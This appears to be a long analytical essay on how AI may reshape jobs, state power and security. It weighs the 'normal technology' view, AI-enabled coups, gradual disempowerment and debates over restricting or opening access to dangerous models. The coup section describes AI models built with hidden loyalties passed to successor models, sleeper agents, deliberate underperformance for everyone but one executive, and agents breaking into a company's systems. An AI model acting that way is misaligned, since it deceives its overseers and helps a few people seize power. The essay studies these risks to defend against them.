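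Narayanan and Kapoor also deny that AI is, in any useful sense, more intelligent than people who use AI. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a critique of their essay, objects that this is almost true by definition, because any improvement in the machine also counts as an improvement in the people using it. It cites chess, where teams of a human and a computer once had an edge over computers alone, but by around 2013 the human contributed nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor regard chess as a special case in which speed of calculation matters unusually much. The critique responds that AlphaFold raised the accuracy of protein structure prediction from about 40% to about 90%, although a lack of speed was not what had held people back.

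The distinction between capability and power still seems useful, because a highly capable system with no permissions can do less than a mediocre one that runs a power grid. But the distinction is less reassuring than the essay suggests. A capable agent may obtain access that nobody meant to give it, as happened at Hugging Face, or organisations may hand over access because doing so is profitable. The essay also leaves out military AI, where commanders may have strong reasons to grant such access quickly.

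### Which countries gain

If use matters more than invention, the first country to build a technology need not gain the most from it, as the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). As Narayanan and Kapoor summarise his argument, countries differ greatly in how well they can spread innovations through their economies, and this difference has a major effect on their power and growth. A policy based on Ding's argument would put more effort into helping ordinary firms use AI, through measures such as training and digitised records, and less into reaching a milestone first.

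A simple model shows when faster adoption can make up for later access. Country A gets a technology a year before country B, but A extends it to another 3% of its economy each year and B to another 6%. If each use is worth the same in both countries, B catches up two years after A began, when both have reached 6%. If each use stays worth 1.5 times as much in A, B catches up four years after A began. If each use stays worth twice as much in A, B does not catch up until A begins to run out of places to use the technology.

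Ding's argument is therefore convincing when followers can get technology nearly as good as the leader's. It weakens if the leader's advantage in capability is as large as the follower's advantage in diffusion. Narayanan told the July conference that no capability milestone would unlock AI's economic potential, so there was no race to win. A speaker in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma* made a more modest point: armies, governments and companies all have difficulty putting a model to use, so having the best model on its servers gives a laboratory only part of what it needs.

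### Jobs and misuse

The argument about slow adoption applies to AI's effects on jobs but not to its misuse, a narrower scope than readers often assume. In May 2026 the journalist Derek Thompson asked in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) whether AI is normal. He agreed that its effects on jobs had been slow, but thought its dangers in computer security and biology were not normal at all. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) replied in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that they had always made two separate arguments, one about jobs, which rests on slow diffusion, and one about misuse, which rests on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a capability, because an attacker can cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI.

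Narayanan uses software development to illustrate the argument about jobs. He divides the work into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering something the team can answer for. Writing code was perhaps a third of that work, and in his view AI is not shrinking the rest. He also cites radiology. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton advised people to stop training as radiologists, predicting that machines would surpass them within five years. Radiologists have since adopted AI enthusiastically, and their numbers have grown.

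Slow adoption by institutions doesn't stop a criminal who has a good model, because a criminal doesn't have to retrain staff. It can even make misuse worse, since the defenders are mostly institutions. A hospital has to find money, test updates and schedule downtime before it can fix a flaw that an attacker could exploit in an afternoon. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that schools, hospitals and power grids face real risk, and they propose investing in resilience. Biology is somewhat different, because making a pathogen still requires materials, equipment and practical skill, so the need for unwritten knowledge slows attackers too.

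### Could AI do its own integration?

Factories needed people to redesign them, but a capable enough AI might do the redesigning itself. theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, sees no reason why AI could not do anything a person does, including managing other AIs. If a model lacks some skill, a company can pay people to be recorded at work and train the next model on the recordings. That would turn much unwritten knowledge into data.

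Part of the essay's evidence is out of date. In 2025 the essay noted that social-media recommendation systems still needed about a million lines of code around their learned models, including hand-written business rules, but AI now writes much of that sort of code. The essay's better reply is that many barriers lie outside any technical system. Air traffic control still uses mid-20th-century technology, despite the obvious drawbacks, because institutions have failed to reform it. AI can probably shorten the stages of adoption where skilled labour is scarce, but it has much less effect where someone must give permission. Nobody knows how much of the economy faces each kind of barrier, and the essay's examples come disproportionately from regulated fields.

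New companies could also run on AI from the start and take enough customers from older ones to put them out of business, so AI could spread without the older companies reorganising. Narayanan answers that a world in which AI owns companies and hires and fires people would be dystopian even if the AI were well aligned. That is a reason to prohibit such companies, but not to expect them to fail. Narayanan and Kapoor describe their view as a prescription as well as a prediction, and this answer relies mostly on the prescription.

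### Is the past a good guide?

Electricity may be the wrong comparison for AI. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that earlier technologies assisted human thought, while AI can replace it. It also argues that search engines, social media and smartphones, which spread within years, are closer precedents than the personal computer, and that a slow change can still be unprecedented. Taken far enough, the argument that AI will follow past patterns would rule out any change larger than those already recorded.

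Narayanan and Kapoor reply that people confuse access with use. In a survey they discuss, most American doctors reported using AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% used a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% a year earlier. This is a fair answer to Scott Alexander's point about doctors' rapid uptake, though the figures are now old. It does not settle which technology to compare AI with, because 40 years of electrification cannot show how a technology that performs mental work will spread. The critique nevertheless concedes that the essay is probably closer to right than wrong on whether the labour market will be unrecognisable by 2035.

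### A few fast adopters

Average adoption might matter little if a few organisations move far ahead of the rest. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicts that automation will expand the effective workforce of each leading laboratory from thousands to hundreds of thousands. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 455*, estimates at least a 60% chance that AI research with no human involvement will happen by the end of 2028. Clark co-founded Anthropic, so he is well informed but also has a stake in the subject.

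Narayanan replies that recursive self-improvement, humanlike AI, economic transformation and superintelligence are different things, and that none of them implies the others. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* also separates faster improvement in models from wider effects on society, and suggests that better capabilities will remove fewer of the barriers than people assume. This is persuasive for economic growth that depends on thousands of other organisations, but less so for a cyberattack or a new product that one company can sell everywhere online.

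The authors are also less certain here than their general thesis suggests. The essay says its argument holds no matter how much progress in AI methods speeds up. Yet they say in a footnote to the guide that they are more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement is achieved, and by July 2026 Narayanan was defending the framework "unless and until" some discontinuity occurs. METR has found that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed. This is not such a discontinuity, but it makes the exception more important than it looked in 2025, when the guide described the field as nowhere close to recursive self-improvement.

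### What would count against the view

Slow change so far is weak evidence for either side, because both expected it. *AI 2027* forecasts that the largest effects will come after AI research has sped up, so an ordinary-looking economy in 2026 does not refute it. Rising benchmark scores can't settle the question either, because Narayanan and Kapoor also expect them.

They did make two testable predictions about capability: that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. *AI is Not Normal Technology* cites an estimate by the Forecasting Research Institute that AI will match the best human forecasters by mid-2027. On persuasion, it cites an experiment in which GPT-4 usually beat human opponents in debate when it had personal information about the listener. But winning a debate is not the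 same as getting someone to act against their own interests, so the experiment doesn't test the prediction directly. If both predictions fail, the claim that people with simple tools are already near the limit in such tasks would be hard to defend, though the argument about slow organisations could still hold.

Rapid adoption in high-stakes work would be more direct evidence against them. As of 2025 they had seen none, even where no regulation prevented it. If hospitals or courts gave AI real responsibility within a few years of a suitable product appearing, and the results remained good, the limits they describe on the speed of adoption would look much weaker. If adoption were fast but the systems failed as Epic's did, they would be wrong about speed but right to warn about deployment.

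Researchers could test this view without waiting decades by comparing organisations that get the same new model. If the view is right, those that add the model to their existing routines should gain little, and those that rebuild their work around it should gain much more, as with the electric motor. If firms that changed almost nothing got most of the benefit, and got more each time a better model arrived, then capability would be producing the effects that Narayanan and Kapoor attribute to institutions.

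## The view that control over AI inside institutions decides the outcome

An organisation that rebuilds its work around AI also changes whom it depends on. A tax office that replaces its clerks with software no longer needs the clerks to turn up, but it does need the cooperation of whoever controls the software. People who hold the third view think who controls the AI matters more than how capable it becomes or how fast it spreads. Two countries could have the same models and use them equally widely, yet one could stay a democracy and the other become a dictatorship because different people could give the AI orders.

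*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, Forethought, 2025) starts from the fact that rulers, generals and employers have always needed other people's cooperation. Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, and any of them can refuse an order or leak it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) adds that states have paid for schools and extended political rights partly because they needed skilled workers and motivated soldiers. This need for cooperation puts pressure on those in power even where the constitution is weak. AI that could do the jobs of soldiers, officials and workers would remove that pressure.

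In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an interview from August 2025, Davidson gives the example of soldiers who took power in Ghana. They could not run the country without the rest of society, and discontent spread so widely that they eventually handed power back to a more democratic government. Davidson thinks that with sufficiently powerful AI, they might have replaced the people who would not cooperate.

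### Seizing power with fewer people

In a military coup, officers use troops to replace the government. In an executive coup, a head of state removes the checks on their power one by one, for example by filling the courts and the legislature with loyalists, as in Venezuela. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but military coups are rare in mature democracies, where soldiers are loyal to the constitution and expect their colleagues to be loyal too.

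A few battalions may be enough to carry out a military coup. Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that few soldiers want to fight their own side, so most will back whoever they expect to win. Plotters therefore capture a radio station and announce that they have won, and every unit that fails to resist makes the announcement more believable. Davidson told AXRP that an automated army would be vulnerable in the same way. If a tenth of it obeyed the plotters and the rest did nothing during a constitutional crisis, the plotters could win.

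Forethought names three things that would make such a coup easier. One is an AI workforce loyal to a single leader. Suppose a head of state wants to replace soldiers with robots while a rival power is arming. As commander-in-chief, the leader can reasonably ask that the robots obey orders from the top. The developers train them to follow both the law and the leader, but in the rush nobody decides which takes priority. When the leader later gives an illegal order, some of the robots carry it out, and there are no soldiers to refuse. This could happen even if nobody was planning a coup when the army bought the robots. This route requires deep integration, because AI must have replaced the people in the army or civil service who could have resisted.

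Another danger is a hidden loyalty, which would probably start inside an AI company. A chief executive could replace research staff with obedient AI and order it to make the next model secretly loyal to him or her. That model would help to build its successors and pass the loyalty on. An army might then buy a system that behaves perfectly in every test but later takes orders from the chief executive instead of its commanders. Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", models that hide their aims until they can act on them, though a loyalty that survives several generations of models would presumably be much harder to build. For such a coup to work, AI would have to be integrated first into the developer's own research and then into the government or armed forces.

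Exclusive access means that a few company executives or officials have AI that surpasses the best human experts at weapons design, hacking or political strategy, while their opponents do not. Of the dangers considered here, it depends least on other institutions. It could happen because development becomes too expensive for most companies, because a government merges the leading projects, or because one developer automates its research and pulls ahead. Exclusive access also makes the other dangers worse. For example, it would help an executive make a model loyal to them in a way that nobody else could detect. A secretly loyal model could in turn give that executive exclusive access to its full abilities by deliberately performing badly for everyone else.

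| Route to power | What it relies on | Must the army already use autonomous AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering military AI to act | Loyalty to one leader | Yes |
| Activating military AI that has a hidden master | Hidden loyalty | Yes |
| Hacking military AI | Exclusive access to hacking ability | Yes |
| Building weapons in secret | Exclusive access to weapons design, plus automated factories | No |
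| Dismantling checks from within the government | Exclusive access, or loyal AI in the civil service | No |

So access alone is not enough for some of the plans that rely on it. For example, a plan to hack an army's automated systems can work only after the army has automated. Davidson puts the overall risk at about 10% over the next 30 years, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*. This estimate can only be a judgement, because there are no past cases to count.

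### How many workers one project could run

The argument about exclusive access depends partly on how much labour one developer could command. Forethought estimates that by 2030 a single AI project could have the equivalent of 5 million to 50 billion human workers. The calculation is simple:

workers = (total computing power ÷ computing power per copy) × (hours an AI works ÷ hours a person works)

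An AI can work all 8,760 hours of the year and an average American works about 1,800, so each copy can work as many hours as almost five people. Forethought assumes that each copy will need as much computing power as a human brain, which it puts at 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. Both ends of the final range imply the same total, about 10²³ operations a second. Dividing that by 10¹⁷ gives a million copies, and by 10¹³ gives 10 billion. The ten-thousand-fold uncertainty therefore comes from not knowing how much computing a brain does.

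The estimate's boldest assumption is that AI matches the brain's efficiency. It also assumes that computing power keeps growing, which Epoch AI judged feasible in *AI 2030* (September 2025) after looking at investment, data, hardware and energy. Finally, it assumes that the project uses its computing power to run copies rather than to train new models. The project could also run fewer, faster copies. A copy that thought ten times as fast as a person would do 30 eight-hour days of thinking every day.

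About 20 million people work in research and development worldwide. The low estimate is a quarter of that and the high one is 2,500 times as large, so the advantage could be anywhere from strong to overwhelming. Even 5 million tireless weapons designers would be alarming. But they would have to wait for experiments, materials and factories, just as AI researchers wait for computing power, and building a secret army would also take robots.

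### Losing influence without a coup

Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose control even if nobody tried to seize it and every AI system did what its owner asked. People influence the economy and the state explicitly, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but also because neither can work without them. This second kind of influence is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

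In the United States, labour has received about 60% of national output for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of that output. Companies make what people want because people have money, and most people have money because they work. If AI did the work, the money would go elsewhere, and companies would serve whoever received it. A government that lived on taxes from AI profits would have less reason to care whether its citizens were educated or healthy, and less reason to fear those citizens if it also had automated police and soldiers.

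The argument about culture is more speculative. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so a belief that ruined its followers tended to disappear when their communities failed. If AI systems wrote and passed on most of a culture, a harmful belief might spread without healthy human followers. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and this text entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour even in another company's model. The harm was small, and one chatbot is weak evidence about whole cultures, but the case shows an idea spreading partly because machines reproduce it easily.

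Kulveit and colleagues argue that the connections through which the state might correct the economy, or public opinion might correct the state, can also spread harm from one to another. A company that replaces its staff with AI can spend some of the profit on lobbying and advertising to win friendlier laws and public attitudes, which let it automate more. Even without AI, the tobacco industry influenced both policy and public attitudes for decades.

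Correcting one problem can also make another worse. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year, of which people earn 60 by working. After automation it produces 500. People earn 50 by working, and the state taxes AI companies to pay them another 70. Their income has doubled, but their work now accounts for 10% of output, down from 60%, and more than half of their income depends on the state's goodwill. Redistribution has protected their income, but it has also given the state more power over them at a time when it needs them less. Similarly, rules to protect people from manipulative AI content give the state more control over what people read.

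Kulveit and colleagues call this kind of outcome relative disempowerment, in which people may live well but have little say in decisions. In absolute disempowerment, people cannot meet basic needs, for example because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Conditions might look fine for a long time as the first turns into the second. In a simple model in the paper, wages rise while AI takes over the early tasks, then collapse before it has taken over all of them. Good wages in the first years of automation would therefore be weak evidence against the theory.

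### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine make a similar argument about incentives in *The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 essay series. They argue that governments and companies invest in people because people bring in taxes and profits or can threaten their hold on power. Once AI brings in the taxes and profits instead, investing in people no longer pays. Parents may still want human teachers, but the state will have less reason to fund schools.

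The name "intelligence curse" comes from the resource curse, the tendency of countries with great mineral wealth to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies. A "rentier state" gets most of its income from a resource such as oil rather than from taxing its people, so it gains little by making them more productive. Drago and Laine expect the AI version to be worse because AI keeps improving, whereas oil runs out, which gives governments a reason to develop other industries. AI could also replace the soldiers and officials that oil states still need.

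The evidence from oil states is mixed, as Drago and Laine acknowledge. They cite a comparison by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned slightly over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources, and each had had the same autocratic ruler since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per 1,000 live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog argue that autocrats with oil money pay for welfare when they fear a revolt. Drago and Laine answer that AI surveillance and cheap autonomous drones would give autocrats much less reason to fear one. If they are right, a future ruler in Oman's position would have less reason to pay for welfare.

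Another weakness of the oil analogy is that rivals can build a better or cheaper AI model at any time, whereas an oilfield stays valuable because nobody can make another one. This makes it hard for an AI company to live off one model. That is a good objection to the idea that the laboratories will become the new rentiers, but a weaker objection to the argument about states. If competition shifts profits from the laboratories to chipmakers, landowners and power companies, a government can tax those instead and still not need its citizens' work.

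Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5% of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, while oil brings in about 30% of state revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. If the corporate tax share rose towards those oil shares, states would be depending less on people's work, but people would not necessarily be worse off, since Norway has one of the highest standards of living in the world.

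### Keeping power divided

If the danger is that too few people control AI, the obvious remedy is to let more people use it. Forethought proposes sharing different abilities with different groups. It would give skill at political strategy to almost everyone, because that skill does little harm when both sides have it. It would give hacking ability first to those who secure critical systems. Auditors and ordinary employees would get AI that can do AI research, since otherwise nobody could detect a sophisticated hidden loyalty in an AI system. Weapons design would stay restricted, but several government bodies, including the legislature, would control access to it.

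Armies should also buy from several suppliers, so that no single one could subvert the whole force. This works only if the suppliers' own suppliers are also independent of each other. If three manufacturers use the same laboratory's model to design their drones, that laboratory could put the same hidden loyalty into all of the drones.

Another proposal is to train AI to obey the law and refuse illegal orders, as a conscientious official would. But Davidson told AXRP that in the United States it might currently be legal to program military robots to follow the head of state's instructions. Inserting a secret loyalty may not be a crime either. Someone also has to interpret unclear laws. If the AI follows the intentions of whoever wrote its rules, those people gain enormous power. If it defers to a court, the court could stage a coup. If it relies on its own reading, a clever leader may find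 a loophole. Forethought has no neat answer and recommends testing models on a huge number of awkward cases before anyone relies on them.

Limits on what one person may command seem more reliable, because they do not depend on the AI's judgement. If each officer controlled only a small group of autonomous weapons, a general who wanted to use many of them would still have to persuade human subordinates. Another option is to require several people to approve large operations, possibly with a court able to veto them. Forethought also suggests an off-switch that does not depend on the AI model. All of these could slow an army down, so governments might drop them in a crisis.

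A determined leader could remove many of these safeguards. Forethought replies that many people who seize power are opportunists, and that safeguards are harder to abolish without an explanation when they already work and impose little burden. That seems right for a chief executive who happens to get an opportunity, but it is less convincing for a popular president with a legislative majority.

None of this would stop people from slowly becoming unnecessary. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine propose keeping them necessary for as long as possible. They want companies to build tools that make workers more productive, rather than agents that replace them, and models that small firms can adapt with their own local knowledge. They also want technical defences against pandemics, cyberattacks and rogue AI, so that governments have no excuse to restrict access to the technology, and more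 democratic institutions to control what remains.

In 2025, Drago and Laine thought there were at least a few years to do this, because METR's trend at the time implied that AI would need almost seven years to do month-long software tasks with 80% reliability. That now looks optimistic, because METR later found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. Drago and Laine accept that people will eventually seldom be able to compete with AI, but they hope that by then ownership and control of the AI economy will be spread widely enough to protect people.

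Kulveit and colleagues are more pessimistic. They discuss mandatory human oversight, taxes on AI revenue and limits on what AI may own, but expect most such measures to help only temporarily. Each measure sacrifices some of AI's value, so companies have a reason to evade it and countries that don't adopt it gain an advantage. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

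### Sharing, misuse and Mythos

Every additional user of a dangerous capability is another possible source of misuse. Suppose that each organisation with access has a 2% chance a year of letting the capability reach someone who would misuse it, and a 50% chance of noticing and stopping an abuse by the developer. If these chances are independent, five organisations give about a 10% risk of a leak each year and a 97% chance of stopping the abuse, while fifty give a 64% risk and a nearly 100% chance. The first few organisations provide most of the protection and the rest add most of the risk, which is roughly why Forethought recommends giving only a handful of trusted parties access to the most dangerous capabilities.

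In practice the chances are not independent, because five agencies that answer to the same president might all keep quiet. Who the parties are therefore matters more than how many there are. Even a small group is exposed to hackers. In the LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, a reader pointed out that a hacker could do what the insiders could by impersonating a trusted insider or altering the training code. For this reason, Forethought's plan includes strong security, which has to hold against the company's own senior executives as well as outsiders.

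Exclusive access became less hypothetical in April 2026, when Anthropic restricted the release of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find software flaws, and decided who else could use it. Through Project Glasswing, the company first gave access to organisations that would repair their own systems, which is close to the order of access Forethought had recommended a year earlier.

The arrangement is a weak check on Anthropic itself, though, because a company that hosts a model can withdraw access. A partner that came to suspect the developer might lose the model when it needed it most. Holding the weights would make the partner more independent, but would also add another place they could be stolen from. Giving a government institute or an auditor a legal right to access might be a reasonable compromise.

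Mythos probably does more to make some kinds of coup feasible than others. A model that finds and exploits software flaws reduces the number of skilled hackers a plotter has to recruit, and so the number who might refuse or reveal the plot. A small group could use it to disrupt communications at a critical moment. But it could hack a robot army only if one already existed. It also cannot patrol a capital or replace a civil service, so the people plotters would find hardest to replace are still mostly soldiers.

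### Courts, voters and owners

The petrostates also provide evidence that existing institutions can protect a democracy. Drago and Laine cite Masi and Ricciuti (2019), who found that most countries became less democratic after they discovered oil, but that those which were already fairly democratic did not. Norway had been a stable democracy since 1905, with honest officials and an active press, long before it found oil. Its sovereign wealth fund now holds more than $300,000 per citizen. A country with strong courts and elections might handle AI equally well.

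The comparison with Norway is encouraging but incomplete, because its government still needed Norwegians to staff its ministries and army, and oil revenue replaced only some of their taxes. A long democratic history also does not rule out a gradual executive coup. Venezuela had been a fairly healthy democracy for decades before it had one.

Shareholders could lose control of companies even though they would own the machines, which might give them more protection than workers have. Their ownership depends on courts to enforce it, and owners who cannot follow what their AI managers are doing may still receive dividends but no longer make the decisions. Kulveit and colleagues mention the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution with most of the advantages and still lost power to entrepreneurs.

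Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, objects that accounts of gradual decline leave out conflict, since people notice what is happening to them, argue about it and organise. He also complains that feedback in *Gradual Disempowerment* only ever makes things worse. This is slightly unfair, since Kulveit and colleagues do ask why people would not notice and stop the process. But they say much more about why resistance might fail than about how strong it might be. If millions of people lost their jobs while their votes and strikes still counted, a government might well restrict AI long before it could do without those people.

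Jedlička also expects upheaval to start before very advanced AI arrives, because people will act on what they expect it to do. That makes a smooth slide into irrelevance less likely, but Forethought lists turmoil over lost jobs and bitter new political divisions among the things that make coups more likely. A backlash could produce sensible laws or a leader who promises order and asks for emergency powers.

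### How advanced the AI would have to be

Forethought says that all three of its risk factors require AI far beyond the systems of 2025. The scenario in *Gradual Disempowerment* needs no sudden jump in AI capabilities, but it also depends on very advanced AI, because people become unnecessary only if AI can do nearly all their work, including physical work, at a lower cost. Anyone who doubts that AI will reach that point has good reason to doubt the extreme outcomes in both accounts.

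Progress since then has been uneven. By late 2026, AI was doing a growing share of the work inside the laboratories, where a hidden loyalty would begin, and Mythos had shown what a large lead in hacking might look like. There has been less progress toward robots that can fully replace soldiers. Slow adoption by the army and the civil service would also reduce some of the risk, but not the risk from a laboratory that kept its best model to itself.

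Some abuses need much less. Governments often have legal powers they rarely use because they lack the staff. A leader who wanted to prosecute opponents selectively would once have needed hundreds of investigators to read their tax returns, contracts and messages, and some of them might have refused or gone to the press. AI could do most of that reading without surpassing human experts, and the courts and police could otherwise stay as they are.

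## Restricting, delaying or opening access to dangerous capabilities

Restricting a dangerous capability to a few people or organizations makes misuse less likely, but it also gives them more power over everyone else. How bad this tradeoff is depends partly on how long the restriction lasts. If rivals can reproduce a withheld model within months, both the public's protection and the holder's advantage are brief. Much of the disagreement over such models is about how long rivals would take to reproduce them and what anyone could do in the meantime.

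The AI capabilities that worry people most are helping with cyberattacks and biological weapons. Some want to stop these capabilities from spreading at all. Others would delay the spread while defences improve, focus mainly on making society harder to hurt, or publish the models so that defenders everywhere can use them.

### Keeping capabilities out of most hands

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) sets out the fullest plan for nonproliferation. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They start from the fact that even hostile governments want to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists. After the Soviet Union collapsed, for example, the United States helped Russia secure its uranium and chemical weapons. Because a pathogen copies itself, one successful attack could kill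 an enormous number of people, so a defence that stops most attempts may not be enough.

The plan controls chips, model weights and the use of hosted models. Anyone selling advanced AI chips would need a licence that names the buyer, and inspectors would check the chips' locations against records. A chip could estimate its position from signal delays, to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, and shut down if it was in the wrong country. AI companies would restrict access to the weights to vetted staff who need it. Hosted models would refuse dangerous requests, with filters as a second barrier. Virologists who proved their identity and purpose could still get help, as in the trusted-access programmes that developers now run.

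The plan is less strict than the comparison with uranium suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues think that no company could realistically keep its model weights from a superpower's spies, and that trying would take years and drive away foreign researchers. They aim to stop terrorists and rogue insiders, and accept that rival states will have the same capabilities. Terrorists could still get those capabilities if a rival state let its companies publish their weights, so Hendrycks and colleagues propose an international ban on releasing the weights of any model as skilled as an expert virologist.

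Such a ban is conceivable for biology, because no government benefits from people making plagues at home. It may be too late for hacking, because in August 2026 the Chinese company Zhipu AI (known abroad as Z.ai) published the weights of GLM-5.3, a model that can build working cyberattacks by itself.

### A moving frontier and a fixed danger

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, agrees that the danger is real but thinks that lasting nonproliferation cannot work. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she distinguishes policies that target the frontier, meaning the most advanced systems at any given time, from policies that target a fixed level of capability. The latter cover every system that can do a particular thing, such as help a novice attack a power grid, however old or small the system is.

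Developing AI at the frontier costs more every year, so only a few organisations manage it, and a regulator can find them. But the cost of reaching any fixed level of capability falls every year, which gives the regulator more and more people to watch. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi et al., 2024) gives the example of GPT-3. Training it in 2020 took at least an estimated $4.6 million of computing, and two years later Mosaic offered the same performance for a tenth of that. At the same rate, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost $1 million in four years. A rule that now covers a handful of companies would by then cover university departments and small firms.

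Toner imagines a world in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. At first, inspectors would have to watch only the big enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Inspections would become both more intrusive and less effective.

Toner would rather use the delay to prepare than try to make it permanent. The adaptation buffer for a capability begins when people can clearly see it coming and ends when bad actors can easily get it. Governments and companies can make the buffer start sooner by testing for dangerous capabilities earlier, or end later by keeping new models closed for a while. In early 2025 OpenAI said its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats, so in Toner's view the buffer for that capability had already started. The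 time could be used to teach power and water companies about the attacks they will face, build the best models into defensive software, screen orders for synthetic DNA and stockpile protective equipment. Toner offers these as illustrations and claims no expertise in cybersecurity or biosecurity.

The two sides are closer in practice than their slogans suggest. Toner supports limited restrictions that allow time to prepare, and finds that many people who argue for nonproliferation, when pressed, want a delay of only a year or two. The two sides disagree about what to do when that time runs out. Someone committed to lasting nonproliferation then has to tighten the controls, which means more surveillance of more people, while Toner would accept that the capability has spread and rely on whatever defences exist by then. Those defences may be inadequate, and Toner says that a very fast advance,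 or a new technique that suddenly made published models better at hacking, could leave too little time.

### Resilience first

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that restriction gains enough time to deserve most of the effort. They argue that a government serious about nonproliferation would have to restrict open weights, then access to hosted models, and perhaps the movement of researchers, with no obvious place to stop. They also point out that earlier software controls nearly did serious damage. In the 1990s the US government restricted exports of encryption, which later made online banking and shopping possible, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software.

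The best precedent for advocates of open access is a class of tools that find software flaws automatically. Fuzzers, for example, feed a program huge numbers of strange inputs until something breaks. They have found flaws on a superhuman scale for years, and anyone can download them. Defenders got more out of them than attackers did, partly because defenders had better access to the systems under test.

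This argument is a good answer to worries about AI finding flaws, but a weaker one to worries about AI exploiting them. A fuzzer typically reports a crash, which someone with rare skills then has to turn into an attack. GLM-5.3 can both find flaws and turn them into attacks. Kapoor and Narayanan also concede that the early years of internet attacks were painful, with 15-year-olds able to take down major websites, and that AI could upset the balance between attackers and defenders again.

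The argument that nonproliferation is brittle is stronger. Nonproliferation relies on a single chokepoint, so a cheaper way to train models could defeat it everywhere at once. Good backups, by contrast, help protect a hospital whichever model an attacker uses.

Bernardi and colleagues work out where such protection can act. An AI system does harm through a chain of events: someone develops it, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the use succeeds, and the success causes wider damage. Restrictions act on the first two steps. "Adaptation" acts on the rest and takes the spread of AI as given. For an attack on a power grid, it could mean:

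- **avoidance**, which makes the attempt harder or riskier, for example through agreements to prosecute hackers across borders;
- **defence**, which makes the attempt less likely to succeed, for example through AI tools that protect the grid's software;
- **remedy**, which limits the damage afterwards, for example through spare equipment and plans for rapid repair.

Modest improvements can combine to cut expected damage substantially without restricting any model. If the number of attempts, the share that succeed and the damage from each success all fall by half, expected damage falls to an eighth.

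Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation between agencies, and that the US federal government is not known for handling these well. Restricting a few AI companies is much easier, which is why it tempts governments. But if building resilience will take years at best, that is also a reason to delay the most dangerous models in the meantime. Kapoor and Narayanan partly accept this, since they count voluntary tests before release as a mild intervention that could give defenders time.

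### Open weights and marginal risk

Nobody can take back an open-weight model once it is released, which makes it both attractive and hard to control. A hospital can run one without sending patient data to a supplier, adapt it to its own work, and know that nobody will change or withdraw it. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists these benefits, and AISI also uses open weights for its own safety research. Bernardi and colleagues add that open release spreads decision-making power and makes markets less concentrated. That may be the most important benefit for anyone who fears that a few companies or officials will monopolise AI.

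Open models can help with defence too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. Hugging Face's chief, Clem Delangue, says that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic of open release whom the article also quotes, calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Hugging Face is a software company with many engineers, so its experience is probably better evidence of what is possible than of how a typical hospital would fare.

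Defenders of open weights ask critics to show **marginal risk**, the harm that a release makes possible beyond what people could already do with existing tools. If a model only repeats what is in a library book, publishing it adds little risk, however alarming the subject. The test is sensible, since almost any useful technology would fail a test that ignored existing tools. But the result depends heavily on the baseline. Now that GLM-5.3 is public, another open model with the same skills adds little risk. Each model in a series could also pass the test while the total risk grew. If each of ten releases raised the expected harm by 10% over the last, the harm after the tenth would be about 2.6 times the original level. Comparing every release with a fixed baseline, such as the tools available at the start of 2026, would show this increase.

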